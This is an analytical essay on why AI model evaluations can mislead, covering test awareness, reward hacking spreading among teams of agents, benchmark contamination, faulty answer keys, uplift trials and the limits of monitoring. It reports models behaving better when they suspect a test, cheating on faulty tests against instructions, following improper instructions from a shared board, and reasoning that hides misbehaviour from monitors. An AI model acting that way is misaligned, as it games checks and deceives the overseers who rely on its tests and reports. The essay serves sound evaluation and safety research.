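An experiment can give stronger evidence than a correlation. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with misuse, increased modestly, while other tests showed little change, according to results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic also suggests a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model spots suspicious requests, so it would ask this with real users too.

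The largest reported effect comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well, which is different from the model working out for itself that it was being tested. Even so, the difference between the two versions is a good reason not to assume that older findings of small effects still apply.

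Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In the simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell how much this affected the model's decision to attack. If the model attacked only because it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt, the test overstates the danger. The institute was reluctant to accept this conclusion because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions.

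Tests can understate a model's rate of misbehaviour much more if the model often recognises them without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.2% of test runs and mentions being tested in half of them. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so all the misbehaviour comes from the other half and the rate in real use would be 0.4%, only twice the measured rate. But if the model silently recognises another 48% of the runs as tests, all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining 2%, and the rate in real use could be 10%.

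Apollo Research therefore said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. METR (2026) drew a similar conclusion in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it means METR needs some other kind of evidence, since neither good nor bad test results would reassure it.

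### Realistic tests and internal inspection

Making tests more like real use gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to its models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new ending. Another model simulated any tool responses. When a judge model compared the simulated endings with the originals, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests.

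Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's advantage over Sol did not come from expressed awareness of being tested, although unspoken awareness could still have contributed.

Replaying old conversations has limits. A model may detect that it did not write the earlier messages. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of a conversation and found that the original model's style still affected how real the conversation looked. OpenAI warns that its staff's coding tasks differ from those of outside customers. Old tasks also cannot include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

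European regulators now measure cars' emissions on public roads as well as in laboratories. The closest equivalent for a language model is to monitor it in real use, but monitoring finds a fault only after the model has acted on it. That delay is acceptable when the fault results in a clumsy email, but much less acceptable when it results in an attack on a power station.

Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that the model does not express, and suppressing that activity lets researchers test whether that awareness affects behaviour. This is probably the most promising way to test the premise directly. However, it requires access that most outside evaluators lack, which METR says makes the checks it wants impossible in ordinary pre-release testing. Suppression is also imperfect, and thezvi notes that by some measures it reduced Opus 4.6's statements about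 being tested more than the model's unspoken awareness. Reading a model's written reasoning requires less access but is becoming less reliable, since OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

### Teams of agents

It is hard to ensure that people use a general-purpose model only in the ways that were reviewed. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Apollo had only three days to test a near-final version of the model before its release. Developers also increasingly combine agents into teams, and reviewing one agent alone may reveal little about how it behaves in a team.

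*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming task with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to get around the test and to report the problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test.

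Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. After an agent saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had not seen anyone else cheat, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they received that sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. The sentence contained no instruction to cheat, and a reviewer could easily have approved it.

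Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A rejected program still shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents were more effective when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

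Models also differed widely. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore does not always lead a model to cheat more, although the study included only one Anthropic model.

### Why separate validation is not enough

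Suppose a reviewer tests one agent, finds a 7% cheating rate and approves a team of 16. If the agents act independently, about one of them will cheat in each round, and there is a 69% chance that at least one will. But if the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 see it, then at Vaid's 94% rate about 14 of them will cheat in the next round. That is about 13 times as many as the reviewer would expect from the single-agent test, even though the test measured that agent's rate correctly.

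Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the same argument about harm in general. They work for the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. When agents respond to each other, they argue, the total harm is no longer the sum of what each agent would do alone. In a simple version of this idea, each agent's chance of cheating is *a* plus *b* times the share of agents who cheat, so that share settles at

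*x* = *a*/(1 − *b*)

With *a* at 7%, the share is 7% if agents ignore each other (*b* = 0), 14% if *b* is 0.5, and 70% if *b* is 0.9. Testing each agent in isolation can reveal *a* but not *b*. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that agents built on the same model share its faults, so adding more of them does not spread the risk. Their own figures are illustrative, and they leave open how large these effects are in practice.

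Evidence from real systems is less clear than Vaid's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents appear to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. But the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged the cheating without causing it. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw, but planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test. The experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but we can infer little from them about how often it does.

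The obvious remedy is to test the team as well as its members, as engineers do on the right arm of the V. Reviewers can put an agent in a team with a badly behaved member and see how the agent responds. OpenAI ran such a test with a message board full of improper instructions, which GPT-5.6 Sol followed in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Developers can also make contagion less likely by accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, as Vaid recommends.

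Testing teams of agents soon becomes impractical if the teams keep changing. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 different pairs and 1,013 different teams of two or more, without counting variations in the number of each kind or the order in which they act. A bank can thoroughly test a fixed team of four agents, but not an agent that deals with whatever agents its customers and suppliers send. It therefore has to limit what that agent can do based only on what those outside agents tell it, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

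## When test and outcome data are unknown or missing

Requiring a person to approve every payment limits the harm an agent can do, even if nobody can predict its behaviour. Reviewers need evidence to justify giving it more freedom, and in bank validation most of that evidence comes from data. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance mentions out-of-sample tests, which use loans that were not used to fit the model, and out-of-time tests, which use loans from a different period. Bank validation relies on five assumptions about such data, which usually hold for the loan formula.

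| Assumption | Why it holds for the loan formula |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can inspect the development data | The bank has the records of its past loans |
| The test cases are new to the model | The bank holds back some loans for testing |
| The test cases resemble future use | Next year's applicants will be much like last year's |
| Reviewers know the correct answers | Each borrower either repaid or defaulted |
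| Outcomes arrive | The bank learns within a year who defaulted |

For a frontier model, all five can fail.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

The bank's reviewers could see that its loan data included no recession. Outside reviewers can rarely make a similar check on a frontier model, because its training data are usually unavailable, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. They therefore can't tell which subjects the data cover badly, or whether the data include test questions or answers, a problem called contamination.

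A few developers publish their training data, including the developer of OLMo 2. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched that model's training data for problems from MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Of the 346 problems long enough to search for, 183 (53%) contained a 15-word passage that also appeared in the training data. Most of these matches were probably in collections of mathematical text, since only 8% of the passages appeared in the ordinary web pages Anand searched.

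Even with access to the data, a search for matching words misses paraphrased questions. *Excess Separability* cites research in which paraphrased questions escaped such searches and still raised scores. A benchmark can also become contaminated after the search. New benchmarks soon spread to code repositories and discussion forums, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a benchmark with no contamination today may be in the next web crawl.

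### How contamination changes a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 test questions and answers 80% of new questions correctly. It gets all 30 memorised questions right and 56 of the other 70, so its score is 86%. A second model that has memorised none of the answers and scores 84% is better at answering new questions but ranks lower.

If reviewers know the share of memorised questions, *c*, they can recover the accuracy on new questions from the score *s*:

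(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Evaluators rarely know *c*, the share of test questions a model has already seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and got 13.8% by searching the web for the questions and 72.5% by probing models for signs of memorisation. If a model answers every contaminated question correctly, a score of 86% would mean 84% accuracy on new questions under the first estimate, but only 49% under the second.

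The formula also assumes that a model always gets a memorised question right. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested how much exposure helps. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended only on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. It still helped when Singh paraphrased the tasks.

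If exposure added only 10 points on the 30 contaminated questions in the example, the score would be 83% instead of 86%. But Singh tested two fairly small models on unusual tasks, and the gain varied with the model and the task, so reviewers have no standard correction to subtract from a score.

### The limits of detection

Testers who can't see a model's training data often give the model the beginning of a test question and check whether it can complete the rest word for word. Anand examined this method on seven models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, appeared to have memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Short endings are often easy to guess. When the models saw the first 80% of each problem from a 2026 competition, held after all seven were released, they still completed 6.2% of the problems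 exactly. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n".

The method can also miss contamination. An earlier study gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the words in each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. A model that other developers built from it completed only 2.6%. That model may have kept some benefit from the exposure while losing the ability to recite the text, though Anand notes that the result does not prove this. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed more directly that later training can hide the signs of contamination while scores stay inflated.

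Testers can avoid many of the false alarms by leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete and by comparing it with unrelated models on the same question. If all the models complete the question, its ending was probably predictable. Using this comparison, Anand still found signs that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorised 11.4% of problems, compared with less than 2% for the models from other families. A positive result from a careful test is therefore fairly good evidence of contamination, but a negative result is weak evidence that there is none.

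Evidence that a model was trained on test data is more convincing when the model produces details it could hardly have guessed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test for such details on a benchmark of 500 real software faults. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to elicit task details from three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that those tasks were in the models' training data, but the test does not estimate how many of the 500 were.

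### No single population of uses

Even a test made entirely of new questions has to reflect how people will use the model. A bank can randomly sample 1,000 of last year's personal loan applicants, and its model's error rate on them is a reasonable estimate for next year. A general-purpose model has no such population to sample from, because one customer uses it to draft emails, another to write code and a third to ask about a rash.

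A model has no single overall accuracy, because the score depends on how testers mix the tasks. Suppose a model gets 95% of emails and 60% of tax questions right. Its accuracy is 91.5% for an office where 90% of requests are emails and the rest are tax questions. It is 67% for an accountant who asks about tax 80% of the time and uses the model for emails otherwise.

A developer could sample its own traffic, which would give the right mix of uses for its current customers as a whole. This helps it decide what to improve, but the mix changes as people find new uses, and it may be wrong for every individual customer. Payzun and colleagues call benchmarks "sampling instruments" for this reason.

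Averages are even less useful for assessing misuse. An attacker picks the request most likely to work, so a model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests may offer little protection if the attacker can keep rephrasing until one succeeds. Testers need to search for the worst case, and they cannot randomly sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

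Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. A loan default is easy to define, so a bank knows what its formula predicts. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" are much harder to define, and a high score on a test of either may reflect some other ability. For example, some school competitions ban calculators, so their problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on those problems may still struggle with larger numbers.

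*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and filtered them by keyword, then with a language model, then by hand. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each of the 445 remaining benchmarks.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
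| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions in the review were contested, meaning that experts disagree about what the term covers. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. These judgements are somewhat uncertain, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that developers use for safety decisions.

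Two recent physics tests show why the definition matters. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) asked 22 models to carry out whole research projects, from reading the literature to writing a paper. No setup succeeded in more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that AI has mastered physics or that it is bad at it, depending on which score they saw. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a good question.

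Construct validity also affects what counts as contamination. Most of the models in *TheoPhysEval* did about as well without internet access as with it, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. Memorisation would invalidate a test of reasoning from first principles, but not a test of whether a model can do a physicist's calculations, since physicists learn the literature too.

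### When the answer key is wrong

The official answer to a hard test question can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors. They then checked with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in the human solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers turned out to be right.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined questions from six benchmarks and decided whether the model, the grader or the question was at fault. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. In one case, the grading software gave the model no credit for answering *P*/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6*P*/18.

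GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark of expert-written questions rose from 47% to 79% after the corrections. Removing questions could explain this rise, because Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of the 202 as flawed. If all the model's original correct answers were among the 116 that remained, dropping the others alone would have raised its score to 82%. Their result for another benchmark is stronger evidence because they kept 49 of the 50 questions. They repaired 29, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

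Checking only the answers marked wrong can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the model's answer contains the same mistake as the official solution, it is marked correct and nobody rechecks it. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some experts who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* used AI tools, so their solutions were not always independent. Reviewers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct.

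Wrong answer keys can lower a model's score and contamination can raise it, so each can hide the other. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The tests for one task rejected any program that did not contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that the instructions never mentioned. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most about 84% on the benchmark's 500 tasks without contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's release notes that the task had left out.

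OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the advice. The best score had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass, so some faults can raise a model's score.

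### Private test sets

The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new questions and keep them secret, which OpenAI recommends despite the cost. Testers can also use recent material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026.

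Once new test problems are published, later models may train on them. This could happen with the 50 problems that Chandra and colleagues published with their results. Private questions can also be exposed during testing. A tester who runs them through a developer's service sends them to the developer, so the tester needs an agreement that the company will not keep them for training.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check a secret answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, was 32.3% on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own for 56 of the challenges. The model scored 82.6% on these, with the wording of the questions unchanged. The choice of challenges explains at most a small part of the gap, because even if the model had failed all 14 that the physicists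 left out, the published score would imply only about 40% on the other 56. The rest must come from how the two groups ran the test, how they graded it, or which answers they treated as correct, and outsiders can't find out which without the official key.

Keeping a test set private is the best way to prevent contamination, but faulty answers are easiest to find when the set is open. A reasonable compromise is to let independent experts check the answer key in confidence, and to publish some of the questions once testers have stopped using them. Private questions can still measure the wrong ability or leave out the way a particular customer uses the model.

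### Why catastrophes leave no record to test against

Developers have no series of past outcomes to backtest against for the harms that worry them most, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic or acting beyond human control. Nobody wants to collect this data by letting such harms occur, since even one would be unacceptable.

The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence of safety. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. If each year is an independent trial with the same risk, four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53%, at 95% confidence. Even this limit is too low for the newest models, because people were using much weaker ones for most of that time.

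Precautions also prevent some outcomes from being observed. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Similarly, a developer that blocks a dangerous request never learns whether this prevented an attack or only turned away someone with a harmless purpose, such as a student.

Developers and governments therefore measure things that would make a catastrophe possible or might precede one. They must then infer from each measurement how likely a catastrophe is.

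### Capability thresholds

A developer can decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, then test a model for them instead of waiting for somebody to use them. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an outside test of the model's hacking ability. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It concluded that using the model offensively could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

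Success in such a test is good evidence that a model has an ability. To infer that an attack is likely, a reviewer must also estimate how many people would attempt one and whether defenders would stop them. Failure is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability, attackers could not supply the missing skill themselves, and there is no easier route to the same harm. The last condition is doubtful here because many hospitals and water companies probably run systems that are far from fully hardened.

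Thresholds are still the most practical substitute because a developer can apply them before release. They are strongest when a model fails by a wide margin at something that every route to the catastrophe requires. Such failures become rarer as models improve.

### Controlled trials of how much a model helps

A model that can answer expert questions may still not help a beginner do anything dangerous. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had internet access, and about half also had leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks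 that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

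The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished the sequence that the trial could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so their results do not contradict each other. But a reviewer who treated on-screen answers as a measure of laboratory skill would probably have greatly overestimated the danger.

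Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from a trial's results requires several more steps. Terrorists may be more skilled or more patient than the volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates. A dangerous virus may be harder to make than the trial's harmless stand-in, and an attacker would also have to obtain materials and release the virus. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and developers have released several generations of models since it began.

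Forecasters have tried to estimate how a trial's result would change estimates of real-world risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they predicted a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. This makes the assumption explicit and easier to debate, but such outbreaks are too rare for anyone to check the forecasts. The forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters saw the completed trial's results and each other's answers, but they could still be wrong because they relied on the same evidence.

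### Incident reports and monitoring of real use

Incident reports describe real events, so they can reveal dangers that no tester thought of. A single case, such as OpenAI's August incident with an unreleased model, is enough to prove that a kind of failure is possible.

Reports are much worse at showing how often failures happen. Suppose developers report 10 incidents one year and 30 the next. If people used the models three times as much, the rate of incidents per use has not changed. If developers also became twice as likely to report an incident, the rate has halved. To infer the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents, a reviewer also has to assume that the two have similar causes, as with injuries and deaths in Waymo's crashes. A reviewer who knows that one model sometimes deletes the wrong file may still know little about whether another would help someone build a weapon.

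Monitoring gives a better denominator, because a developer knows how many conversations it checked. But the developer doesn't know how many failures the monitor missed. For example, when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's endings for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors catch half of all such cases, the true number is 68.

The same uncertainty applies when a monitor finds nothing. If it checks *n* independent conversations and catches a share *r* of the failures, the 3/*n* bound becomes

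3/(*rn*)

If a perfect monitor raised no alarm in a million conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate would be three per million. If the monitor caught only half of failures, the limit would be six per million, which allows 6,000 failures in a billion conversations. Developers can estimate *r*, the share of failures a monitor catches, by planting known failures and counting how many it finds. This assumes that real failures are no harder to spot, which is a weak assumption when a person or a model is trying to avoid detection. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
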